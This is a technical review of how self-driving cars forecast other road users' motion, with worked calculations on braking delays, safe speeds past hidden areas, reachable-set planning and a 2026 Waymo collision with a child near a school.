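| Forecast too fast | 19 |
| Missed a turn | 19 |
| Rare event, such as leaving the road or an illegal manoeuvre | 27 |

Forecasts that were too fast were slightly less common than forecasts that were too slow, although with only 100 scenes the difference could be due to chance. If hidden hazards and red lights caused most large errors, forecasts that were too fast should be clearly more common. Missing evidence could still explain some of the slow forecasts, for example if a light turned green and a waiting car pulled away. The researchers classified what went wrong with each path but did not record whether the predictor lacked such evidence.

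The count also leaves out scenes in which one of the six paths included the stop but had a very low probability, because minFDE does not depend on the paths' probabilities.

Some errors on turns came from poor use of evidence. In scenes with a turn of at least 45 degrees, DONUT's final error was 2.04 metres, compared with 2.39 metres for the earlier predictor it was based on, although both used the same kinds of input. In one example, a car was driving near the middle of the road to pass a row of parked vehicles. The earlier predictor forecast that the car would move back too soon and hit them, although they were in the scene data. DONUT forecast that the car would keep a safe distance.

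### Unexplained stops, unmapped driveways and waiting cars

*Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (Prutsch, Schinagl and Possegger, 2026) contains the cases closest to SAIL's obstructed scenes. Its streaming predictor updates its forecast as new data arrive, and uses the end points of its previous forecast to select which parts of the map and which road users to examine more closely. The paper tests the predictor on Argoverse 2 and shows six failures.

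In two of the six scenes, a vehicle stopped for a reason that was unknown or undetected at the time. Both fit the missing-evidence explanation well, though again nobody tested it by supplying the missing evidence. In a third scene, a vehicle turned into a driveway that was not on the map. Information was missing here too, but no road user was hidden, and a better map might have been enough to predict the turn.

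The other three vehicles were waiting at junctions and it was unclear where they would go, so these failures have little to do with sudden emergencies. The predictor received only motion and lane data. The state of the traffic signal might have helped, as might a turn indicator if one was flashing.

*SHARP* (2026), which describes another streaming predictor, reports similar failures: a stop for an undetected reason, an unmapped driveway and a waiting vehicle that later turned right. It adds little independent support, because it uses the same dataset and explains the failures in almost the same words.

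Streaming tests show that some early forecasts fail only because the evidence they need arrives later. Prutsch and colleagues compared forecasts made three and five seconds into each recording, and the later ones were generally more accurate, sometimes even after a very poor start. But the later forecast was sometimes worse. A sudden stop near the end of a recording could fall beyond the first forecast's six-second horizon but within the second's, so the first scored well only because its test period ended before the stop.

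### Failures with the cause in view

*KEPT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a different kind of failure. KEPT forecasts the self-driving car's own path, so it is closer to a planner than to the predictors above. Its vision-language model, which processes images and text together, takes seven images from the front camera, along with similar scenes from a database, and produces a path for the next three seconds.

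Wang and colleagues show three failures of the predictor KEPT on the nuScenes dataset. In the first, KEPT did not slow down for a car trying to merge from a side road. In the second, it stayed behind a slow vehicle when the human driver moved to the right. In the third, it stopped unnecessarily at a junction where a bus was standing ahead, although the human driver had turned left safely. The relevant vehicle was visible in all three cases.

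Wang and colleagues then rewrote part of the text instructions for each scene and ran the model again. All three paths moved close to the human driver's. The original images therefore contained enough evidence for a better path, at least when the instructions directed the model to it. But they wrote the new instructions after identifying each mistake, so the instructions may have supplied part of the answer. A car on the road would need to recognise the merging vehicle without that help.

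## How wrong is constant velocity in an emergency?

A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate a travels v·t − ½at² metres in t seconds, instead of the v·t that a constant-velocity forecast assumes. It stops after v/a seconds, having covered v²/(2a) metres. The forecast error is therefore:

- ½at² while the vehicle is still moving
- v·t − v²/(2a) after it has stopped

While a car is braking, the forecast error does not depend on its initial speed. One second after braking at 8 m/s² begins, the car is 4 metres short of its forecast position whether it was travelling at 10 m/s or 30 m/s. Speed matters once the car has stopped, because the forecast position keeps moving forward at the initial speed.

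The table below gives the errors for three emergencies. A car travelling at 15 m/s brakes at 8 m/s², as in the earlier example of the 1,000 cars. Another car swerves into the next lane, 3.5 metres away. It accelerates sideways at 4 m/s² for the first half of the manoeuvre and decelerates sideways at the same rate for the second half. A pedestrian standing at the kerb starts to run, accelerating at 2 m/s² to a top speed of 4 m/s.

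| Time after the change | Braking car | Swerving car | Running pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1 m | 0.5 m | 0.25 m |
| 1 s | 4 m | 2 m | 1 m |
| 2 s | 16 m | 3.5 m | 4 m |
| 3 s | 31 m | 3.5 m | 8 m |
| 6 s | 76 m | 3.5 m | 20 m |

The swerve has the smallest long-term error, but 3.5 metres is enough for the forecast to show an occupied lane as empty. The pedestrian reaches the middle of the nearest lane in about 1.3 seconds, while the forecast still places them at the kerb. A car at 15 m/s covers about 20 metres in that time.

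### Does a new forecast correct the old one?

A self-driving car makes a new forecast several times a second, each starting from the latest position and speed, rather than driving for six seconds on one. It should therefore discard a bad forecast long before the error reaches 76 metres. *A Kinematic Model for Trajectory Prediction in General Highway Scenarios* (2021) notes that constant-velocity and similar models are accurate over short horizons in common situations. A forecast that is replaced after a tenth of a second may not need to be accurate for longer than that.

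The best evidence for this view is PDM-Closed, a planner introduced in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). It forecasts all other traffic at constant velocity for the next eight seconds, simulates several possible paths for its own car and picks the best. In two versions of a closed-loop test, where the simulated car's decisions affect what happens next, it scored 92 and 93 out of 100. Constant-velocity prediction is evidently good enough for a lot of ordinary driving.

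In an emergency, the correction also has to arrive in time. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, 20 metres apart. The leader brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after 14 metres. The follower brakes equally hard, but only after a total delay of τ seconds, so it travels 15τ + 14 metres. Because the braking distances are equal, the cars collide only if 15τ is more than 20, which happens when the delay is longer than 1.33 seconds. More generally, the delay must not exceed the time gap, which is the distance between the cars divided by their speed.

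The margin for error is small near the limit. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, the follower hits the stopped leader at 6.3 m/s (23 km/h).

The limit is also lower if the follower has weaker brakes or the leader stops unusually quickly. If the follower can brake at only 6 m/s², it has 1.02 seconds. If the leader hits something the follower could not see and stops after 5 metres, the follower has 0.73 seconds, even with equally good brakes. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues, 2025) includes such chain collisions in its analysis of motorway braking. When the second vehicle hides the first one's braking from the third, the third can react only after the second does, so the delays add up.

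### Why each new forecast is still too optimistic

The 1.33-second limit assumes that the follower brakes fully as soon as it responds. A constant-velocity forecast does not prompt full braking, because each new forecast assumes that the vehicle ahead has just stopped braking. The next table shows how hard the follower would need to brake at each moment if it were still travelling at 15 m/s.

| Time after the leader brakes | Leader's speed | Gap | Braking needed if the leader keeps its present speed | Braking actually needed |
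|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 11 m/s | 19 m | 0.4 m/s² | 4.2 m/s² |
| 1 s | 7 m/s | 16 m | 2.0 m/s² | 5.9 m/s² |
| 1.33 s | 4.3 m/s | 12.9 m | 4.4 m/s² | 8.0 m/s² |

After half a second, easing off the throttle would be enough if the forecast were right, but the follower actually needs to brake firmly. Suppose the follower updates its forecast eight times a second, measures the leader's speed perfectly, has no other delay, and always brakes exactly as hard as the latest forecast requires. When the leader stops, the follower is still travelling at 11 m/s with 7.6 metres left. Stopping in that distance would require braking at 8.2 m/s², slightly more than its brakes can provide.

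Real planners keep a safety margin, and many cars have a separate emergency braking system, but that protection does not come from the forecast. UNECE, the United Nations commission that publishes international vehicle regulations, requires such a margin in Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping. At 15 m/s, a passenger car must keep a time gap of about 1.54 seconds, or 23 metres. It must also avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, with some exceptions for vehicles that cut in.

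A long following gap can make up for a poor forecast. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, followed a car that braked to a stop. It had no collisions in 120 runs, but its median time gap while cruising was 8.5 seconds, so the test is weak evidence of how well it would cope with a gap of 1.33 seconds.

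Updating a plan more often can make driving less safe. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, tested a network that predicts the self-driving car's own path. On nuScenes, the car collided in 2.98% of six-second simulations when it never updated its path, 2.49% when it updated every two seconds, and 3.95% when it updated every half second. At a busy junction in Frankfurt, updating every half second instead of never raised the collision rate from 1.4% to 14%, because small errors moved the car into positions that its training did not cover. Training the network on its own simulated mistakes cut the 14% rate to 5.8%. The study tested only predictions of the car's own path, and the other vehicles replayed recorded motion and could not react, so it doesn't show that updating forecasts of other traffic is harmful.

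### Where the 1.33 seconds go

The delay begins with sensing. A lidar that scans ten times a second may take up to 0.1 seconds to record the first sign of braking. Lucas-Estañ and colleagues also allow 0.1 seconds between detections, although they note that some systems update 50 times a second.

The tracker must then detect that the leader is slowing, which is difficult because measured positions contain errors. Suppose each position is typically wrong by 10 centimetres, and the tracker calculates speed from two positions, one at each end of a time window. A longer window reduces the random error in the calculated speed, but it also includes motion from before the braking.

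| Window | Typical random error in speed | Time until the estimate falls by 1 m/s when the leader brakes at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.4 m/s | 0.18 s |
| 0.5 s | 0.28 m/s | 0.35 s |
| 1 s | 0.14 m/s | 0.50 s |

With the shortest window, a drop of 1 m/s is smaller than the usual random error, so a car that reacted to it would repeatedly brake unnecessarily. The half-second window makes false alarms rare but takes twice as long to reveal real braking. Trackers normally use better methods, such as a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with a prediction from the earlier ones, but these also trade false alarms against delay.

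"Constant velocity" can refer to quite different forecasts. *Kinematic Single Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Baselines and Applications with the NGSIM Dataset* (2019) reports that researchers use the name for different filters, often without enough detail to reproduce the results. *A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections* (2026) compares its learned model with three constant-velocity baselines that estimate speed over different windows, to show that the model beats more than just the noisiest one.

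*AI2-Active Safety* (2025) compares forecasts that hold a vehicle's latest acceleration and turning rate constant with forecasts that use the average of each over the recorded history. The averaged version had the lowest mean error of all the models tested, 0.42 metres, narrowly beating a learned model. An engineer who tunes a tracker for average accuracy may therefore add smoothing that makes it slower to recognise an emergency.

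After estimating speed, the car still has to compute a new plan. He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured an average of 522 milliseconds from perception to decision on a full-size vehicle running Autoware, of which 369 milliseconds went to passing messages between programs. Letting the programs share memory cut the total to 290 milliseconds. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports a similar end-to-end delay of 277 milliseconds for a student team's driverless racing car, compared with 600 to 700 milliseconds for typical human drivers.

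Finally, the brakes take time to build up force. *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty* (2026) models this as a lag in which the actual braking approaches the commanded braking at a rate proportional to the difference between them. A lag with a time constant of 0.2 seconds adds almost as much stopping distance as a pure delay of 0.2 seconds, which adds 3 metres at 15 m/s. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) quotes the same 0.2 seconds for braking from a 2015 study.

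| Stage | Delay | Distance at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next lidar scan | up to 0.10 s | 1.5 m |
| Recognising the change in speed (half-second window) | 0.35 s | 5.3 m |
| Processing and replanning (Autoware average) | 0.52 s | 7.8 m |
| Brake response | 0.20 s | 3.0 m |
| Total | 1.17 s | 17.6 m |

The figures come from different vehicles and from the calculation above, so the total delay is only a rough guide. With that delay, the follower avoids a collision by about 2.5 metres. If it could brake at only 6 m/s², the same delay would cause a crash at about 5 m/s. The processing time is also an average, so a single slow cycle could use up the remaining 0.16 seconds.

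*SWIFT* (2026) tested the effect of delay in the CARLA simulator by holding back each of its driving system's commands for a fixed time while traffic kept moving. The driving score fell from 75.6 with a delay of 100 milliseconds to 50.2 with 500 milliseconds and 11.3 with one second. The delay affected steering as well as braking, so these scores don't measure rear-end collisions alone.

Cars already on sale can respond even more slowly in ordinary driving. *openACC. An open database of car-following experiments* (2020) reports response times of 1.9 to 2.7 seconds for the adaptive cruise control of four high-end cars, whose shortest time gaps were only 1.2 to 1.3 seconds. Because those gaps are shorter than the response times, a car relying on cruise control alone would hit the car ahead if both braked equally hard. But the tests used mild changes of speed, and the researchers say that emergency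 braking systems need to be measured separately.

Emergency braking systems can also act late because of a wrong forecast. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) lists the reasons for late braking in reconstructed crashes. In some crashes, the car did not detect the other road user in time. In others, it detected them, but they then changed speed or direction, so its estimate of the time and place of the crash was wrong. Some systems also deliberately wait while the driver could still steer clear.

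### Road users who have just appeared

The follower at least had a good estimate of the leader's speed before the leader braked. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked lorry has no motion history. A single position gives no velocity, so the software has to start from a guess, such as zero or a typical walking speed.

A second position measured a tenth of a second later hardly helps. With the same 10-centimetre errors, the speed estimate is typically wrong by 1.4 m/s, about walking pace, so the car cannot tell whether the person is walking or standing still. Half a second of observation cuts the error to 0.28 m/s, but a car at 15 m/s travels 7.5 metres in that time. The position errors may also be larger at first, because the centre of the visible part shifts as more of the person comes into view, and this shift can look like movement.

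Radar measures speed from a single reading, but only along the line between the sensor and the object. A pedestrian crossing directly ahead moves almost at right angles to that line, so the measured speed is close to zero.

*ITPNet* describes forecasting from so few positions as still difficult, and trains a network to reconstruct the road user's unobserved earlier positions. Other researchers use camera images, which contain much more information than one or two positions. Neither approach helps before the person comes into view, so the car's speed as it approaches the lorry matters more, as the next section explains.

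### Would constant acceleration be better?

A constant-acceleration model assumes that a vehicle will keep braking or accelerating at its present rate. Until the leader brakes, the model gives the same forecast as a constant-velocity model. Once the leader is braking steadily at 8 m/s² and the tracker has measured this accurately, the model correctly predicts a stop after 14 metres.

But the model needs a lower limit on speed. Without one, it predicts that the car will stop and then reverse, and after six seconds it places the car 54 metres behind where braking began. The error is 68 metres, nearly as large as the 76 metres for constant velocity. *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions* (2019) describes a real case in which a method equivalent to constant acceleration began to predict that a car braking for a red light would drive backwards.

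Measurement error is a harder problem. *SANDO* (2026) explains that an error δv in speed produces a position error of δv·t, while an error δa in acceleration produces one of ½δa·t². Acceleration is also harder to measure, because the tracker calculates it from changes in uncertain speed estimates. With 10-centimetre position errors and three positions half a second apart, the acceleration estimate is typically wrong by about 1 m/s², which adds 4.4 metres of position error after three seconds and 18 after six. *SANDO*'s planner therefore uses acceleration to estimate an obstacle's present motion but assumes constant velocity when predicting its future motion.

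Whether to predict constant velocity or constant acceleration depends on which error does more harm. In the car-following simulations of *Microsimulation of Energy and Flow Effects from Optimal Automated Driving* (2019), predicting that the car ahead would hold its velocity gave slightly worse fuel economy and a much higher risk of collision than predicting constant acceleration with limits on speed. But constant acceleration exaggerates the effect of gentle braking. If a driver slows from 15 to 13 m/s for a bend and then releases the brake, a constant-acceleration forecast made just before the release is 9 metres short after three seconds.

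Models that hold the turning rate constant have a similar weakness. At the start of the swerve in the first table, such a model predicts that the car will keep turning, and after three seconds places it 17 metres to the side instead of 3.5. All these models also predict a single path rather than a range of outcomes. So *PRISA* (2026), which uses roadside lidar to assess collision risk at junctions, could not use constant velocity or constant acceleration for its risk measure.

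### SIREN-Bench: the best average is not the safest forecast

Constant velocity had a lower average error than any learned predictor in SIREN-Bench, the emergency-vehicle test that Zhu and colleagues published in August 2026. In the test, the SUMO simulator manages traffic and determines which vehicles should give way, and the CARLA simulator turns its output into continuous driving and sensor data. The researchers set rules for the emergency vehicle and other drivers instead of scripting their paths. Other drivers ignore the emergency vehicle when its siren is off. When the siren is on, they either change lanes or pull over and wait until the vehicle has passed. A driver with no room to move tries again later, so delays and half-cleared lanes arise from the rules.

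The seven scenes include an ambulance passing between two queues, crossing against red lights and stop signs, and using the hard shoulder to turn right. Zhu and colleagues recorded one episode of 25 to 45 seconds for each scene and tested nine methods on five-second forecasts. Two were simple formulas, constant velocity and the Intelligent Driver Model. The latter adjusts a vehicle's speed to the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap between them. The other seven were neural networks, three trained on motorway traffic and four on city driving.

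| Method | Average ADE, seven scenes | Average FDE, seven scenes | ADE, stop sign with crossing traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1.44 m | 3.73 m | 2.86 m |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 1.86 m | 4.45 m | 3.29 m |
| Best network on average (DeMo with RealMotion) | 1.88 m | 5.42 m | 2.50 m |
| Worst network on average (BAT) | 7.08 m | 12.26 m | 8.40 m |

The averages cover every vehicle at every moment with enough history, including cars the ambulance had not yet affected and cars that had already pulled over and stopped. For the stopped cars, constant velocity is exactly right as long as they remain stopped. Constant velocity is wrong mainly around the moment when a driver brakes or turns aside, which is when the forecast matters most for planning.

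In the scene where cars change lanes to clear the way, constant velocity had an average error of 3.11 metres after five seconds, compared with 3.57 metres for a network called EMP-D. Zhu and colleagues also report the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes. By that measure EMP-D did better, with 4.81 metres against 5.26, because constant velocity's worst errors were larger or more frequent.

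At the stop sign with crossing traffic, constant velocity's error was about four times its error in the easiest scene, and the best network did better there. But only 340 of the 7,062 forecasts came from that scene.

Zhu and colleagues warn that their comparison does not isolate a single cause for the networks' poor averages. The emergency vehicles, the unfamiliar setting and differences in input may all have mattered, since some networks received three seconds of motion history and others five. The researchers also made a new forecast for each vehicle every tenth of a second, so the forecasts overlap heavily and thousands of results describe far fewer separate decisions by drivers. Each scene had only one episode, so even the ranking of the scenes could depend on where the vehicles happened to be.

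## How fast can a car safely pass a place it cannot see into?

A car that can stop within the distance it can see will not hit a stationary object, even one that is hidden at first. This gives a speed limit that needs no forecast. Let v be the car's speed, ρ the delay before the brakes act and b the braking rate. The car travels v·ρ metres during the delay and v²/(2b) metres while braking, so if it can see d metres along its path, it needs:

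v·ρ + v²/(2b) ≤ d

The highest safe speed is therefore:

v = √(b²ρ² + 2bd) − bρ

The table below assumes braking at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

| Visible distance | Highest safe speed, 0.5 s delay | Highest safe speed, 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 5.6 m/s (20 km/h) | 3.9 m/s (14 km/h) |
| 10 m | 8.8 m/s (32 km/h) | 6.7 m/s (24 km/h) |
| 20 m | 13.6 m/s (49 km/h) | 11.1 m/s (40 km/h) |
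| 40 m | 20.4 m/s (74 km/h) | 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) |

The delay matters most when the view is short. Cutting it from 1 second to 0.5 raises the safe speed by about 42% with 5 metres of view, but by only 16% with 40 metres.

The formula gives too high a speed if the hidden object is moving towards the car. When two cars meet at a bend on a single-track lane, each must be able to stop within half the distance between them.

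### Someone steps out from behind a parked lorry

A car passing a parked lorry may have 50 metres of clear lane ahead. The formula would then allow more than 20 m/s, but a pedestrian could step into the lane from behind the lorry only a few metres in front of the car.

Let g be the sideways gap between the lorry and the passing car, and u the pedestrian's speed. The pedestrian reaches the car's path g/u seconds after coming into view. What happens next depends on how far away the car is when they appear:

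- If the distance is at least v·ρ + v²/(2b), the car can stop in time.
- If the distance is less than v·g/u, the front of the car gets past first, although the pedestrian could still walk into its side.
- At any distance between these two, the car can neither stop nor get past.

This danger zone disappears when v·g/u is at least as long as the stopping distance. Dividing both by v gives the condition:

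v ≤ 2b·(g/u − ρ)

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the highest safe speeds are:

| Gap to the lorry | Walking, 1.4 m/s | Walking fast, 2 m/s | Running, 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 3 m/s | none | none |
| 1.5 m | 8 m/s | 3.5 m/s | none |
| 2 m | 13 m/s | 7 m/s | none |
| 3 m | 23 m/s | 14 m/s | 3.5 m/s |

"None" means that no speed rules out a collision, because the pedestrian can be in the car's path before the brakes act. If the car passes 2 metres from the lorry instead of 1, its safe speed rises from 3 to 13 m/s when the pedestrian is walking.

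Slowing down helps even where no speed is completely safe. The time during which a pedestrian stepping out would be hit is ρ + v/(2b) − g/u. With a gap g of 1 metre and a pedestrian walking at u = 2 m/s, this is 0.71 seconds for a car travelling at 10 m/s and about half that, 0.36 seconds, at 5 m/s. A slower car also makes any collision less severe.

### Reachable sets

Reachable-set methods apply this reasoning to every edge of the car's view at once. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, describe one that covers vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. It repeats five steps each time the car updates its plan:

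1. Work out the field of view, defined as the area in which the car is certain to detect every other road user. Nobody can suddenly appear in the middle of this area, but someone could cross its edge at any moment.
2. Place an imaginary road user, or phantom, wherever a lane or footpath crosses that edge and could bring someone into conflict with the car. A phantom in the car's own lane ahead is stationary, which leads back to the visible-distance formula. Other phantoms may have any speed up to an assumed maximum.
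3. Limit how the phantoms can move. By default, pedestrians can reach 2 m/s and cyclists 12 m/s, while vehicles can exceed the speed limit by 20%. Each type also has a maximum acceleration.
4. Calculate every position that each phantom could occupy during each short interval of the next few seconds. This is its reachable set.
5. Accept a plan only if the car's path stays clear of all these sets and ends in a safe state, usually a standstill. If no new plan passes the test, the car continues with the last one that did, which already includes a stop.

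A phantom pedestrian at the corner of a parked lorry could be up to 2.25 metres away after one second and 4.25 metres away after two, including 25 centimetres for the body. A phantom car on a side street with a 50 km/h limit could cover 33 metres in two seconds. If the self-driving car needs two seconds to clear the junction, it must see at least 33 metres up the side street before it enters.

Koschi and Althoff tested the fifth step with a BMW in a car park. The car followed a set path at 2 m/s, and each plan ended with a stop within 1.6 seconds. When a pedestrian blocked the way, the software could not approve a new plan, so the car completed the old one and stopped. It moved on a few seconds later, once the pedestrian had walked away.

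The researchers also ran the prediction software during four 17-kilometre drives near Munich, where it made predictions for about 164,000 detected road users and 212,000 phantoms. They calculated plans for the car afterwards and found a safe one in all but a few situations. The drives are good evidence that the software can cope with busy traffic in real time. But the researchers assumed that the car had an unobstructed rectangular view, 100 metres long and 60 metres wide, so the drives are weak evidence of how well the software handles places hidden by parked lorries.

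### What the guarantee assumes

A reachable set contains a hidden pedestrian's position only if the pedestrian stays within the assumed limits. During the drives near Munich, the software had to raise the 2 m/s limit for 5.8% of the pedestrians it detected, to an average of 3.4 m/s. Koschi and Althoff attribute most violations of their limits to measurement errors or gaps in the map data, but some road users did break them. The software can correct the limit for a pedestrian only after detecting them. A hidden pedestrian who runs out at 3.4 m/s crosses a 1-metre gap in 0.3 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds at 2 m/s.

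The calculated safe speed also depends on which areas of the map can contain hidden pedestrians. Koschi and Althoff let pedestrians occupy pavements and crossings, and users can add other areas. To allow for people coming out of a door, an engineer has to add the door as a place where phantom pedestrians can start. If nobody adds the spaces between queued cars, the method can approve a plan that doesn't account for a child standing in one of them.

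The method also assumes that the car detects everyone within its field of view and that its brakes perform as expected. Even then, the guarantee covers only collisions that would be the self-driving car's fault, so another driver can still hit it from behind. The reasonable limit for a pedestrian's speed is partly a matter for safety standards, which a later section covers.

### Would the car have to crawl?

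The main objection to planning for every possible hidden road user is that the car would hardly move. With a gap of 1 metre and pedestrians who may walk at 2 m/s, the rule above allows no safe speed past a parked vehicle, and many streets are lined with parked vehicles. At a junction where a wall hides the side road, a hidden car could always be about to emerge, so the self-driving car might wait indefinitely unless it edged forward to see better. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues that overestimating risk in this way typically makes driving too cautious. Koschi and Althoff disagree, citing their earlier work.

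*Overcoming Blind Spots* (Moller, Trauth and Betz, 2024) simulates how much a car slows down when it has to limit the harm it could do to hidden pedestrians. The software places phantom pedestrians behind parked cars and assumes that they walk straight across the road at a constant speed. It rejects any plan whose estimated harm, the probability that a collision with a phantom would cause severe injury, is above a chosen limit. With no limit, the car's lowest speed on a street with parked cars was 4.9 m/s. This fell to 3.8 m/s with a limit of 20%, and to 0.7 m/s, about half of walking pace, with a limit of 10%.

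The caution prevented a collision in another of their scenarios, where the car turned left at a junction and another car hid a cyclist. Without a limit on risk, the car braked only when the cyclist came into view, and it hit the cyclist. With the limit, it slowed earlier and avoided the collision. It also slowed when there was no cyclist, because it could not tell whether one was there.

#### Remembering what the car has already seen

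The methods above use only the car's current view, although earlier views may have shown that a hidden area is empty. Wang, Burger and Stiller, in *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking Occluded Areas*, keep track of where a hidden vehicle could still be.

When part of a lane first becomes hidden, their software assumes a vehicle could be anywhere in that part, travelling at any speed up to the limit. It divides these possibilities into small cells, each covering 20 centimetres of road and a 1 m/s range of speeds. At every step it moves the cells forward, allowing for any acceleration between −4 and 3 m/s², and deletes those the car can now see are empty. The remaining cells are the starting points for the reachable sets.

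Suppose a parked van hides a 10-metre stretch of a side road, and the car can see both ends of that stretch. A hidden vehicle moving at 9 m/s or more would come out within two seconds, even if it braked at 4 m/s² the whole time. If nothing has appeared after two seconds, the car can rule out any hidden vehicle that was moving that fast at the start, so it no longer has to plan for one coming out at the speed limit.

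In one simulation, a car approached a main road with part of its view blocked. After about 3.5 seconds, the software had ruled out nearly all the possible hidden vehicles, and the car was free to merge. In another, a slow-moving vehicle blocked the view, and this took about 2.5 seconds. In both cases the car braked less than it would have under the worst-case assumption. Wang and colleagues also simulated 1,000 hidden vehicles moving randomly, and the cells that had not been ruled out always covered every vehicle that was still hidden. However, the simulated vehicles obeyed the acceleration limits that the software assumed, so the test could not show whether real drivers would exceed them.

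*Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) describes a stricter version, which keeps a possible hidden vehicle only if it could have reached its current position by a path consistent with the map, its motion limits and everything the car saw in earlier frames.

Tracking is less useful at a blind corner. The car can see only one end of the hidden stretch, so new vehicles could keep entering unseen from the other end. Wang and colleagues say their method then does no better than the worst-case assumption. Tracking would also be little help with a child behind a parked lorry. A hidden vehicle that has been moving fast must soon come out, but a child can stand still for minutes and then run, so only a direct view of the space behind the lorry would show that nobody is there.

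#### Planning for the next view

A car can also take into account that it will soon see more. Suppose it is 40 metres from a blind junction. If it follows a single fixed plan, that plan has to be safe against a phantom that stays hidden all the way, so the car may start to slow at once. But in another second it will have a better view of the side road, so it can keep its speed until then, provided it could still stop if someone then appeared.

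In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) use a branching plan, with different actions depending on whether the car detects someone. They combine it with tracking of hidden road users and report that the car can drive less cautiously while keeping the safety guarantee. Their evidence comes from a single simulated scenario. The method relies on the car having time to react to what it sees next, and it does not have that time when a pedestrian is less than half a second from its path.

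#### Weighting by probability

The other reply is to slow down only where the chance of a collision justifies the delay, as in the earlier example of the 1,000 cars. Suppose that slowing from 10 to 5 m/s over 20 metres adds two seconds and always prevents a collision. If someone steps out at the wrong moment once in 100 million passes, preventing one collision takes 56,000 hours of total delay, or more than six years. If it happens once in 100,000 passes, it takes 56 hours. Slowing down is hard to justify in the first case and easy in the second.

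Many planners that use probabilities weigh risk against other goals, so they can accept a small chance of a collision in exchange for a fast enough route. They do not guarantee safety. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier planner that uses probability but ensures that the car can always stop. The probability affects only how gently it stops. Where traffic data show that hidden vehicles are rare, the planner allows for one hard stop instead of 100 gentle slowdowns for vehicles that aren't there.

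That compromise works only if the car can stop in time by braking hard. When a child may run out from between two vehicles a metre away, the car cannot be sure of doing so at any speed, so the planner has to decide how much risk is acceptable. That decision depends on estimates of how likely hidden road users are, which the next section discusses.

### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) released a preliminary account in March, based partly on video from the school and the car. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the collision happened at about 8:30 a.m., in clear weather and on a dry road.

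The Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned left onto 24th Street and drove north, with nobody on board, at 17 mph (7.6 m/s). In the oncoming lane, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth one through the right rear door, on the side facing away from the Waymo car. She went round the front of her vehicle and quickly crossed the road between it and a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its right headlight. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

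The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, describes the other vehicles differently. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened NHTSA's investigation five days after the crash, says the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, with several other double-parked vehicles nearby. In the NTSB's account, the SUV was waiting in a queue of traffic. That account is probably more reliable on this point because it is later and draws on video, though it is still preliminary. The difference could matter to a planner because double-parked vehicles outside a school suggest that children are getting out. A queue at a stop sign might look like ordinary traffic, even though a child got out of this one.

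#### Half a metre short

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. At 6 mph (2.7 m/s), a car braking at 7 m/s² needs 2.7² / (2 × 7) ≈ 0.5 metres to stop. Waymo has not published the braking rate, but the result is similar for any plausible value:

| Assumed braking rate | Distance still needed to stop from 6 mph |
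|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 0.72 m |
| 6 m/s² | 0.60 m |
| 7 m/s² | 0.51 m |
| 8 m/s² | 0.45 m |
| 9 m/s² | 0.40 m |

These are upper estimates, since the car was travelling at less than 6 mph.

A slightly lower approach speed would have prevented the collision. Braking over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount, so the car could have stopped from √(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph. This figure does not depend on the braking rate, and any delay before braking would raise it slightly, because a slower car travels less far during the delay. From 15 mph, the car would have stopped with up to a metre to spare. This assumes that the girl came into view when the car was the same distance away.

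The car might also have missed her if it had arrived a fifth of a second later, assuming she was running at 3 m/s. She came from its left and had crossed most of its width when it hit her near the right headlight.

The NTSB places the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone that the car had just left. The car was well within the limit when it crashed. It is unclear from the published figures whether it had kept to 15 mph before that. If it left the slower zone at exactly 15 mph, it would have needed to accelerate at about 0.7 m/s² to reach 17 mph by the time it began to brake, which is gentle enough for ordinary driving.

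#### Would a human driver have done worse?

Waymo says its peer-reviewed model shows that a "fully attentive human driver" in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The company says the difference between 14 and 6 mph demonstrates its system's safety benefit.

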